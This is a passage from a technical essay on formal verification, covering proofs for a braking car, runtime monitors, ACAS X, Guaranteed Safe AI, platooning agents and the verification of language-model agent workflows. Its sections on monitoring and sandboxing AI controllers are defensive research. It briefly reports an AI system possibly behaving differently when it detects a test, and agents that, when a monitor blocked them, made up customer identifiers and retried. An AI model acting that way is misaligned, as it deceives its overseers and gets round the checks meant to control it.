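In dL, [α]P means that *P* holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that *P* holds after at least one run. If "car" stands for the program above, the safety claim for positive *A*, *b* and ε is

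v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b) → [car] d ≥ 0.

In words, if the car starts where it can still stop in time, it never hits the obstacle. If the modeller forgot the braking option, the proof would still succeed, but only because the model would have no runs beyond the point where *C* fails. The same problem occurs in a timed automaton with a missing edge. A separate proof with ⟨ ⟩ can rule this out by showing that the controller always has a permitted choice.

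### When the car may accelerate

A car that brakes at *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. At 20 m/s with brakes that provide 5 m/s², that is 40 m. Before it lets the car accelerate, the controller must also allow for the ε seconds it may have to wait before it can change its decision. If the obstacle is 41 m away, ε is 0.1 seconds, and the car accelerates from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² for that time, it reaches 20.2 m/s and needs 40.8 m to stop, but it has only 38.99 m left.

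The right condition comes from adding up the worst case:

1. In ε seconds of acceleration, the car covers ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *A*ε.
2. Braking from that speed takes (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*), which equals *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b*)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).
3. The sum of the two distances gives the condition *C*:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With the numbers above, this is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 m.

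The proof for any number of control periods uses the invariant *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), which means the car can still stop within *d*. If the car accelerates, *C* guarantees that the invariant holds throughout the period. If it brakes, *d* shrinks at rate *v*. The stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) shrinks at the same rate, since its derivative is *v* × (−*b*)/*b* = −*v*, so the inequality still holds. This step uses the differential equation without solving it, which helps because the solutions of many differential equations can't be written as simple formulas.

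The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in dL. Its core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and researchers have confirmed in both Isabelle and Rocq that the logic's rules are sound. KeYmaera X reduces a claim about motion to ordinary statements about real numbers. An algorithm can decide any such statement in principle, but some take impractically long. To decide these statements, KeYmaera X calls outside software such as Mathematica, which users also have to trust.

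### A correct theorem and a crash

If the road is wet and the brakes provide only 3 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 3) = 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. With an obstacle 42.8 m away, the car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, even if it starts braking at once. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to cars that brake at 5 m/s².

Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that any definitive statement about a system's safety is a statement about a model of it. Engineers allow for the difference between model and system with safety margins, by proving that the result holds for a reasonable range of values. For the car, they can put the weakest braking they expect into the formula. With 3 m/s², the car may accelerate only if it has 70.0 m of clear road. With 1 m/s², an invented figure for ice, it needs 206 m. Making the proof cover a wider range of roads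 therefore restricts the car more on good roads.

### Checking the model while the car drives

Testing on every road is impossible, but a car can compare its own motion with the model as it drives. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that generates the necessary checks from a proved model. It produces two kinds of monitor, which for the car would work as follows:

- A *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. It accepts braking at any time, and accepts acceleration only if *C* holds.
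- A *model monitor* checks each new set of sensor readings. After *t* seconds at acceleration *a*, the speed should have changed by *at* and the distance should have fallen by *vt* + *at*²/2.

Both checks come from a question expressed as a ⟨ ⟩ formula: does the model have a run that leads from the old values to the new ones? KeYmaera X turns this formula into plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate during the drive. It also proves that the safety theorem covers any drive that passes the checks. If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback action, such as braking.

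On the wet road, the car brakes from 20 m/s, and the model predicts 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. The sensors report 19.7 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the car is already braking as hard as it can. If it started braking with 42.8 m of road left, it needed about 24 m more to stop, and the monitor could not have detected this before braking began.

Mitsch and Platzer state that the fallback is provably safe only if reality differs from the model by no more than a known amount and the designers have left enough room for that difference. Without such a bound, the monitor still warns as early as it can, and the fallback may reduce the damage. The monitor also checks the system only when the sensors take readings.

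Sensors also add errors. If the speed reading can be off by 0.2 m/s, a reading of 19.7 m/s could still come from a true speed of 19.5 m/s, so that reading alone is not enough to raise the alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose exact state is unknown.

Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show what the monitors can catch. He proves that the ball never rises above its starting height, assuming for simplicity that it loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so its motion violates the monitors, which shows that the assumption is unrealistic. He also points out that the proof would still hold if the file were renamed from "bouncing-ball" to "car", but this would not make any car safer.

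### From the formula to machine code

The monitors use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot generally compute with. VeriPhy, a tool by Rose Bohrer and colleagues, carries the proof from the model to machine code in stages. KeYmaera X proves the model safe and produces the monitors. VeriPhy then replaces exact numbers with intervals that are certain to contain them. If the car needs 42.814 m and the sensor can only place the obstacle between 42.80 m and 42.83 m, the program cannot confirm that accelerating is safe, so it must brake. Finally, the verified compiler for the CakeML language turns the result into machine code for two families of processor.

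According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a web page about the project, Isabelle checks the interval arithmetic and a verified checker validates the proofs that KeYmaera X exports, so users need to trust less of KeYmaera X itself.

The finished program is a sandbox around an unverified controller. It replaces the controller's unsafe commands and reports when the machine's motion no longer fits the model. This closes most of the gap between design and code that was a problem in the DynamoDB outage, but it does not protect against a sensor that reads 60 m when the obstacle is 40 m away.

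### Aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, and is meant to prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. It chooses its advice from a table of scores that divides possible encounters into about 29 million regions.

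That table is too complex for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead used the laws of motion to work out when each piece of advice is safe. They proved those conditions correct in KeYmaera X and then compared them with the table.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate and gains 39 feet. It takes another 2.4 seconds to gain 100 feet in total. By then the two aircraft are about 5,550 feet closer. They must still be 500 feet apart horizontally, so the advice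 is safe only if they start more than about 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, this distance increases by 5,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues also proved conditions for advice that is safe only if ACAS X can correct it later. They wrote each condition in two equivalent forms. The first is easier to prove because it refers to every future moment, and the second is quick to check against a table because it gives the boundaries directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses refinement to carry this theorem's safety proof over from the first form to the second.

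The comparison covered all 648 billion situations scored in the table and took ten computers about eight days. In some situations, the table's advice violated the safety condition although different advice would have met it. Not every such case is dangerous, because meeting the condition is sufficient for safety but not always necessary. ACAS X is also designed to allow some risk, since pilots would not accept a system that interrupts them too often. But the comparison gave the developers of ACAS X specific cases to examine while they could still change the design.

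Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the tables, not a verification. It assumes perfect sensors and does not cover the values that ACAS X interpolates between stored situations. The theorems also assume that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed and that the pilot follows the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and the older collision-avoidance system gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes pilots obey one of them would not cover that accident. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later modelled the system as a game, a hybrid system in which opposing players control different choices.

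### A neural network inside a proved monitor

Nobody wrote the rules that a neural network follows, and it is hard to prove anything about a large one. A monitor avoids this problem by checking each action the network proposes, so the safety proof does not depend on the network. In the car example, the network can propose any acceleration, but the sandbox passes it on only if the car could still stop afterwards. Platzer describes 2018 work with Nathan Fulton that puts such a sandbox around reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In 2019 they added a way to steer the system back towards safety when it has left the conditions that its model describes well.

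*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, a set of slides, sorts situations by how urgently the system must act. At 20 m/s with the original brakes, the car can do anything for the next period if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. Between 40 m and 42.8 m, full acceleration could make a crash unavoidable, so a cautious monitor makes the car brake. Below 40 m, even immediate braking is too late. The monitor has to intervene only in this narrow band, and the network can optimise comfort and speed everywhere else.

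This arrangement protects the car from the network's bad decisions, but not from bad information. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the monitor relies on that estimate. If that second network fails to detect an obstacle, the monitor never checks the stopping distance for it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a similar structure for powerful AI systems in general. Each system would have a *world model* that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows that the system meets the specification within the model. For the car, these are the equations of motion, the rule that *d* never falls below 0, and KeYmaera X. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability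 of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone inadequate for the most capable systems, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a system for most of the dangers that matter. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool on its landing software. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

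Biology is harder still. Proponents had mentioned DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He also asks how buyers would know that their machine is the one the proof describes.

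Nora Ammann, who runs a research programme based on the proposal, answers many of these points in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly replies that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggests checking only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if one could. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another proponent, says in a comment on her post that he never meant machines to judge new sequences, only to make those on a list that a biosafety board had approved.

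Omohundro's version is easier to defend because it replaces a question about human biology with a question about a machine, though the board's list will still be limited by what the board knows about biology. Lee makes a related point about engineering, that engineers can often build a system to match their model, whereas scientists have to make their model match the world. Chips follow simple digital logic so closely that they can run for years without an error. A fenced warehouse or a railway can also keep out much of what its model omits, but a city street can't.

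A vague model has the same drawback in other domains as the 206 m gap. It has to allow for everything that might happen, so the system must refuse anything that could be harmful in even one of those cases. Ammann considers power grids and supply chains good candidates for this approach, and safe chatbots a poor one because natural language is too open-ended.

Some critics think this concession gives away too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. A commenter on Ammann's post objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. The commenter adds that anyone who really had a guarantee would have no use for a runtime monitor.

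The complaint about domains is fair, but the one about monitors is weaker. A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the two match, and ModelPlex checks this while the system runs. The objection still holds in cases like the wet road, where a monitor may detect the mismatch only when it is too late to act. Ammann suggests verifying an AI system for a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes again. She also describes a design in which a proof need only show that a simpler backup controller could still take over.

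Both sides agree that models will sometimes be wrong. Martinez Suñe, in answer to Dickson, points out that the original proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most *q* in each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a controller that acts ten times a second, with *q* at one in a million, this lower bound is about 96.5% over an hour and 42% over a day. Verifying one hour at a time makes each proof easier, but the risk keeps growing unless each new check also improves the model.

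Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. That is true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody could inspect or use in a proof. Their second and better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets people see and dispute them. For example, the car's designers can argue about whether 5 m/s² is realistic because the figure is in the theorem.

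Ammann's programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has changed its plans. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the agency first hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. It now considers timely international agreement less likely and is focusing on making society more resilient. It has also moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because AI has advanced faster than expected. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where a US programme had already shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Physical systems such as energy and transport come later. For these, researchers would verify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Success in cybersecurity would prevent harm, but it would not answer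 most of Dickson's doubts, because a program is much easier to model than a road or a human body.

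## Checking what an autonomous agent will decide

The software layer above a car's controls decides whether to change lane, join a convoy or return control to the driver. A monitor that keeps the car from hitting an obstacle does not determine whether it should do any of these things. If programmers write this software as explicit beliefs, goals and plans, a model checker can examine its decisions directly.

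### Beliefs, goals and plans

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (the goals it should achieve) and intentions (the tasks it is carrying out to achieve them). Its programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals) and a body (the steps to take). The agent does not learn or invent new plans, which limits what it can do but makes it much easier to check.

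Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, wrote such agents for a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the others follow automatically. A car that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells a member to make room and then gives permission. The car's own driver steers it into the gap, and software then takes over the speed and the steering. Slightly simplified, the car has these plans for joining:

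| What the car believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has no permission | Sets speed and steering to manual, asks the leader and waits |
| It has permission but has not changed lane | Keeps both manual, starts the lane change and waits until it is complete |
| It is in the lane but not yet close to the car ahead | Switches speed to automatic and waits until it is close |
| It is close, and speed is automatic | Switches steering to automatic |
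| Speed and steering are both automatic | Tells the leader it has joined and waits for confirmation |

The agents are written in Gwendolen, a language with a formal semantics for the agent's decision cycle:

1. Turn sensor readings and messages into beliefs, which may create new intentions.
2. Take the first intention in the queue.
3. If it has no steps yet, find the first plan whose trigger matches and whose guard is true, and add that plan's body.
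4. Carry out one step.
5. Move the intention to the back of the queue and start again.

An agent's state consists of its beliefs, goals and queue of intentions. By default, its reasoning cycle is deterministic, so its runs differ only in what it perceives and which messages it receives. A model checker can therefore follow every decision the agent could make by trying each input that a model of the environment allows.

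### Permission to change lane

One safety rule for the car is

□( G join → (¬D change_lane W B permission) ).

Here □ means "at every moment", G "the car has the goal", D "the car performs the action" and B "the car believes". The formula *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does, or forever if *q* never does. The full formula means that a car with the goal of joining does not start to change lane until it believes it has permission.

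Only one plan starts a lane change, and its guard requires permission, so the rule may seem too obvious to check. But the agent checks the guard when it selects the plan, and then carries out one step per cycle. As an invented case, suppose that the leader withdraws its permission in between:

| Cycle | Message from the leader | Car believes it has permission | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permission granted | yes | selects the plan, sets speed to manual |
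| 2 | none | yes | sets steering to manual |
| 3 | permission withdrawn | no | starts the lane change |

This run breaks the rule through the same kind of race as in the DynamoDB outage. A model checker can find the race only if its model lets the leader withdraw permission.

Kamali and colleagues also give a weaker version of the rule: if the car never believes it has permission, it never starts to change lane. The run above satisfies this version, since in the first two cycles the car believes it has permission. A run in which the car starts to change lane three seconds before permission arrives also satisfies it. For brevity, Kamali and colleagues print several of their other safety properties only in this weaker form.

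### The platooning study

The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual code, which also controls the cars in a simulator and small outdoor vehicles in tests. This avoids the usual gap between a verified design and its implementation. But AJPF is slow and has no clocks, so Kamali and colleagues divided the work:

- AJPF checked the decisions of one car's agent, using models of the vehicle and the leader that ignored time.
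- UPPAAL, the model checker for timed automata, checked a leader and three cars, with a simplified automaton in place of each agent.

They sketch a proof that both sets of results hold for the whole platoon. The proof requires that the untimed models allow everything the real surroundings can do, and that no property mixes time with belief, as in "within five seconds the car believes it has permission".

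The agent has 28 beliefs, 14 actions and messages, and 12 goals. AJPF's search of the agent produced 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm reduced the states to 34 by removing the agent's internal beliefs and intentions and merging equivalent states. The researchers then built a 29-location UPPAAL automaton from these by hand, so a mistake could make the timed model differ from the code. The AJPF checks took about 20 minutes and the UPPAAL checks less than three seconds.

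Verification with AJPF showed, for example, that a car that never believes it is close enough to the car ahead never switches to automatic steering. Verification with UPPAAL showed that whenever a car has permission, the platoon member that had to make room has done so. Together with the permission rule, this means a car starts to change lane only after the gap has opened, as long as its belief about permission is correct.

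UPPAAL also confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The times stated for the separate steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the published description leaves 20 seconds unexplained.

The models of the surroundings are the weakest part of the argument. Trying every combination of inputs would have taken too long, so the researchers supplied only inputs they considered realistic. In their first model, every lane change the car requested succeeded, so only a later simulation revealed that the agent had no plan for a failed one. The proof requires the model to allow everything the real surroundings could do, including such failures.

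The study also assumes reliable communication, on the grounds that a platoon dissolves when communication fails. But the agent code verified at that stage did not include the procedure for dissolving the platoon, according to Kamali, Dennis and colleagues' 2016 preprint, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. Adding that procedure and another for coping with shorter delays made the search so large that AJPF could not verify any property.

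### A belief can be false

AJPF guarantees that, in every run whose inputs fit the model, the agent acts only when its beliefs meet the stated conditions. It does not guarantee that those beliefs are true. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that the car has changed lanes, the car may switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane without breaking any of the verified rules.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, can express a stricter requirement. The formula K_car gap ("the car knows that the gap is open") is true in a state if the gap is open in every reachable state that the car cannot distinguish from this one. The actual state is one of these, so the car can know only what is true. The stricter rule is

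□( D change_lane → K_car gap ).

If the gap can close again after the leader has sent its permission, the car can have the same permission in two reachable states, one with the gap open and one with it closed. The car may correctly believe that the gap is open, but it does not know this, so the rule fails. Designers could fix this by making the platoon member hold the gap until the car has joined or given up. Even then, the car's knowledge is relative to the model, because verification covers only the states the modeller included.

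### What agents can achieve together

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For example,

⟨⟨leader, member⟩⟩ ◇ gap

means that the leader and the member have a strategy which ensures that the gap eventually opens. MCMAS, a model checker developed at Imperial College London, checks both formulas about knowledge and formulas in ATL. Its users describe each agent by its possible local states, its actions, and the actions it may take in each state.

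What agents can achieve depends on what they see and remember. Suppose the leader opens a gap near the front or rear and announces the gap's position by radio, and the car gets one attempt to join. If the car can see the gap or remembers the announcement, it can always choose correctly. If it can't see the gap and has no memory, it must do the same thing in both cases, so no strategy guarantees success.

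The same differences affect how hard it is to check an ATL formula:

| What the agents see and remember | Checking an ATL formula |
|---|---|
| The whole current state | Takes polynomial time in the size of the model and formula |
| Part of the state, with no memory | Possible, but the number of strategies grows exponentially |
| Part of the state, with everything seen so far | Undecidable in general |

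An agent with no memory, two actions and 20 situations it can tell apart has 2²⁰ strategies, or about a million, so a checker could try them all. An agent that remembers everything can act differently after each possible history, and histories can be any length. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Țiplea, 2011) proves that this case is undecidable because, as with comparing timed automata, the models can simulate any computer program.

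Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem becomes decidable again in some cases where the agents' observations form a hierarchy, with each agent seeing at least as much as the next. Two cars that each see something the other cannot do not meet this condition.

### A language model that may answer anything

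Because a large language model has no list of guarded plans for a checker to explore, *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the model as an oracle that may give any answer. The oracle sits inside a finite state machine that represents the surrounding software, which passes the model's requests to tools and people. If a property holds for every possible answer, it holds whichever language model is used, just as the safety proof for the car covered every controller that followed the rules.

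One such rule is that no high-risk tool runs unless a person approved it in the previous step. If the surrounding code refuses unapproved requests, the rule holds whatever the model outputs. If the only safeguard is a prompt telling the model to ask first, the rule fails because the model may not follow the prompt. The method therefore separates rules that the code enforces from rules that depend on the model following its prompt. It can also refer to an approval recorded by the code, rather than to whether the model treats the request as approved.

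Fang's experiments test something weaker. They check recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, in 15 artificial scenarios, so they cover only the answers the model happened to give. Analysing finished runs scored 86.67% and simple checks before and after each action scored 80%, a difference of one scenario, which was not statistically significant. The version that monitors the agent as it runs, and so could stop it in time, scored 6.67%. Many violations were spread over more steps than its time limits covered.

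Some of Fang's 23 rule templates have problems of their own. One forbids deceptive answers, but nothing in the state machine can determine whether an answer is deceptive. Another,

¬◇( delete ∧ ◇ email ),

forbids any email after a deletion. In Fang's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary, and the intended fault is that nobody approved the email in between. The formula would forbid the email even with approval. The intended rule is closer to

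□( delete → (¬email W approval) ).

### What more agents do to the cost

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies relevant to specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. Using CTL, a logic for reasoning about a system's possible futures, it compares checking one agent, which takes polynomial time, with checking several together as a composed system, which is PSPACE-complete. The paper describes this as a change in complexity class, not merely a larger instance of the same problem.

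However, the two results measure input size differently. The polynomial bound is relative to the length of a complete list of states, while the PSPACE result is relative to the size of the agents' separate descriptions. Checking the composed system still takes polynomial time in the length of its state list, but that list can be exponentially longer than the descriptions. This growth is known as state explosion, and it can also affect a single agent with many variables.

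Dantas and colleagues also describe ATL checking as undecidable in what they consider the realistic case, because language-model agents cannot observe each other's reasoning. The result assumes that agents remember everything, a condition that appears in their text but not in their summary table. An agent with a fixed context window and fixed storage does not meet this condition. It has finitely many strategies, so checking is possible in principle, though there are far too many to try. The undecidability also concerns which outcomes agents can force, so a checker can still decide whether any run of a finite model breaks the approval rule.

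Writing the right rule is a separate difficulty. In a benchmark cited in the review, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in only 24.8%. Current models probably do better, but the gap shows that being well formed is weak evidence that a specification is correct.

Enforcing a rule can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up customer identifiers and tried again. The study used two small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

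A system called Agent-C had better results by steering the model towards a permitted action as it generates its request. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. But a rule about the order of actions cannot catch an invented customer number. The software has to compare the number with the customer records, and Dantas and colleagues found no system in their review that did so.

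## Language-model agents that exchange messages

When several language-model agents work on one job, the software around them also has to determine who sends what to whom, and who waits. This pattern of messages can be predictable even though the models' answers are not. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), programmers write the pattern as one program for the whole team, and a translation called *projection* derives each agent's program from it. The Python implementation is called ZipperGen.

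### One workflow for the whole team

A global workflow has six possible forms:

- **Empty:** nobody does anything.
- **Message:** one agent sends values to another, which stores them in its own variables.
- **Action:** one agent does something by itself, such as querying a model, calling a tool or asking a person.
- **Sequence:** one workflow follows another.
- **Conditional:** one agent checks a condition on its own variables and chooses between two workflows.
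- **Loop:** one agent checks a condition before each round and either starts the round or moves on to an exit workflow.

The theory treats actions as opaque typed functions. It specifies their input and output types but assumes nothing about how the output depends on the input. A proof therefore covers every answer of the right type that a model might give.

Exactly one agent owns each conditional and each loop and makes its decision, even if many agents take part in what follows. This matters with language models because two of them may give different answers about whether the team has finished.

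Bollig and colleagues' introductory example has four participants:

1. Planner makes a plan for a task and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If it does, Planner sends the plan to Reviewer, a person, who writes a critique and sends it to Orchestrator. If not, Planner records that it skipped the review.
3. In both cases, Planner then sends the plan to Executor, who carries it out and sends the result to Orchestrator.
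4. Orchestrator writes a summary from the critique, if there is one, and the result.

A *message sequence chart* shows one run of such a workflow. It has a vertical line for each agent, with the agent's events in order from top to bottom, and an arrow for each message. Mathematically, a chart is a list of events for each agent. On each channel, the nth send is matched with the nth receive. Every receive must have a matching send, the values sent and received must agree in number and type, and no chain of events and messages may form a cycle.

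The meaning of a workflow is a set of charts. A message or an action has a single chart. A conditional has the charts of both branches, each with an extra event that records the owner's choice. A loop has charts for zero rounds, one round, two rounds and so on. A sequence has every chart that can be made by joining a chart of the first part to a chart of the second, agent by agent.

Joining charts agent by agent means that no agent has to wait for the whole team to finish the first part. After sending the plan to Reviewer, Planner can immediately send it to Executor, so review and execution can overlap. Executor may even finish carrying out the plan before Reviewer objects to it. If the review is supposed to prevent bad actions, the programmer has to write a different workflow in which Executor receives the plan only after approval, because projection preserves that order but does not add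 it.

### Why agents need to hear about decisions

Suppose that each agent simply processes whichever message reaches it first. The example can then go wrong:

1. Planner decides on a review and sends the plan to Reviewer and then to Executor.
2. Executor finishes before Reviewer has opened the plan, and sends its result.
3. Orchestrator takes the result, the only message it has. This is what happens in a run without a review, so it may write its summary without a critique.
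4. The critique arrives, but Orchestrator's program has no step left that would receive it.

From step 3 on, no continuation matches either kind of chart. In the charts with a review, Orchestrator must receive the critique first, and the chart without a review conflicts with Planner's earlier choice.

Projection prevents this by having the owner of a decision send it to every other agent that takes part in either branch. For the example, it produces these programs:

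| Agent | Derived program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan. If it needs a review, send "true" to Reviewer and Orchestrator, then the plan to Reviewer. Otherwise, send "false" to both and record the skipped review. In both cases, send the plan to Executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for Planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the plan, review it and send the critique to Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to Orchestrator. |
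| Orchestrator | Wait for Planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

If the result arrives early, it now waits in its channel until Orchestrator has read the critique. Executor needs no control message because it has no part in either branch. The control messages carry a tag that ordinary messages cannot use, so an agent never mistakes a plan for a decision.

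Some workflows need these extra messages no matter how they are translated. In another of Bollig and colleagues' examples, agent A controls a loop that continues as long as A's coin shows heads. In each round, A tosses the coin again and B carries out one step. Only A sees the coin, and the workflow contains no message from A to B, so B cannot know when to stop without an added signal. Projection adds that signal. If the loop runs for three rounds, B receives "true" three times and then "false".

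### The theorems and their proof

Let ⟦*P*⟧ be the set of charts of a workflow *P*, and let ⟦*D*⟧ be the set of complete runs of the programs derived from it. The function "erase" removes the control messages from a run. For every well-typed workflow, the correctness theorem has two parts:

1. For every *M* in ⟦*P*⟧, some run *R* in ⟦*D*⟧ satisfies erase(*R*) = *M*.
2. For every run *R* in ⟦*D*⟧, erase(*R*) is in ⟦*P*⟧.

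The first part means that the derived programs can do everything the workflow allows, which rules out a set of programs that does nothing. The second part is a form of refinement, since the programs do only what the workflow allows. Deadlock-freedom, a separate result, means that every partial run of the derived programs can continue to a complete run in ⟦*D*⟧.

Bollig and colleagues prove their claims by induction on the structure of the workflow. They first show that a claim holds for a single message or action, then that it holds for a larger workflow if it holds for the parts. The difficult case is a sequence, because agents move from the first part to the second at different times. In the example, Executor may have finished the second part while Reviewer is still in the first.

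The *Zipper lemma* covers the case where some agents have finished their own shares of the first part and started on later work. It states that the other agents can then finish their shares without changing anything that has already happened. Deadlock-freedom follows when the first part is the whole workflow. For loops, the proof needs a second induction on the number of rounds already begun.

Lean has checked all of these results. The Lean correctness theorem explicitly assumes that ordinary messages and actions never use the type reserved for control tags, but deadlock-freedom holds without that assumption. The proofs cover projection as a mathematical function. ZipperGen is a separate Python program that follows the definitions step by step, running each agent as a thread and connecting the agents with queues. A bug in that code could still cause deadlocks, much as HashiCorp's handling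 of heartbeats broke a correct version of Raft.

### When an assumption fails

The theorems assume reliable channels that keep messages in order and have unlimited room, actions that return values of the right type, and loops that end. Each of these can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| No message is lost | Planner's decision never reaches Orchestrator, which waits for it forever |
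| No message arrives twice | B receives "true" a fourth time and takes one step too many |
| Messages stay in order | "False" overtakes the last "true", and B stops one step early |
| Every action returns | The human reviewer never replies, and Orchestrator waits forever for the critique |
| Actions return the right type | A model writes an essay where Planner needs a true-or-false value, so Planner cannot choose a branch |
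| Every loop ends | Two models never agree and keep exchanging arguments |

The first three are easy to satisfy with queues inside one program. Across a network, the channels need protection such as Verdi's message numbering. ZipperGen can also store every message, decision and result in a database, so a restarted workflow continues where it stopped.

The deadlock-freedom theorem holds even if the reviewer never replies, because there is still a legal continuation in which the reviewer does reply. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the person waiting for the summary will receive it. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts and their effect on the semantics to future work.

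Formatting errors were a serious problem for some earlier agent teams. *MASLab* (2025) examines one method that failed unusually often with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Formatting errors caused 57% of its failures on a mathematics benchmark and 22% of those on a set of science questions. Software can now force a model's output to follow a grammar, which removes most such errors but does not prevent false answers that are correctly formatted.

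Programmers can limit loops themselves. In Bollig and colleagues' medical example, two models assess a patient's notes separately, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown". The limit works only if the code that counts the rounds is correct, and the coordination theorems don't cover that code. The theorems also don't rule out both models agreeing on the wrong diagnosis.

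### Session types and choreographies

Researchers worked on deriving local programs from a global description long before language models. A *session type* describes the order and type of messages in a conversation, such as "send a number, receive a yes or no, end". With *multiparty* session types, the programmer writes one global protocol and derives a local type for each participant. A type checker then confirms that each participant's program follows its local type. Programs that pass this check exchange messages in the agreed order and with the right types. Standard systems also rule out deadlock within a single session.

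The usual derivation rejects a protocol if an agent would have to behave differently in two branches without being told which one the others are in. It would reject the review workflow as written, because Orchestrator must next receive a message from Reviewer in one branch and from Executor in the other. The programmer would have to add the missing notification. ZipperGen adds it automatically, so it accepts every well-typed workflow. This adds one message per decision for each other agent involved, even if that agent could have inferred the decision without it.

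*Choreographic programming* is closer to ZipperGen. Programmers write the whole system as one program, and a compiler produces each participant's part, with the resulting system free of deadlock by construction. Many choreographic languages reject a branch that a participant cannot learn about, but HasChor broadcasts the value of the condition, much as ZipperGen does. Bollig and colleagues' contribution is therefore mainly to combine this basic idea with opaque model calls, workflows that a model can generate, and proofs in Lean.

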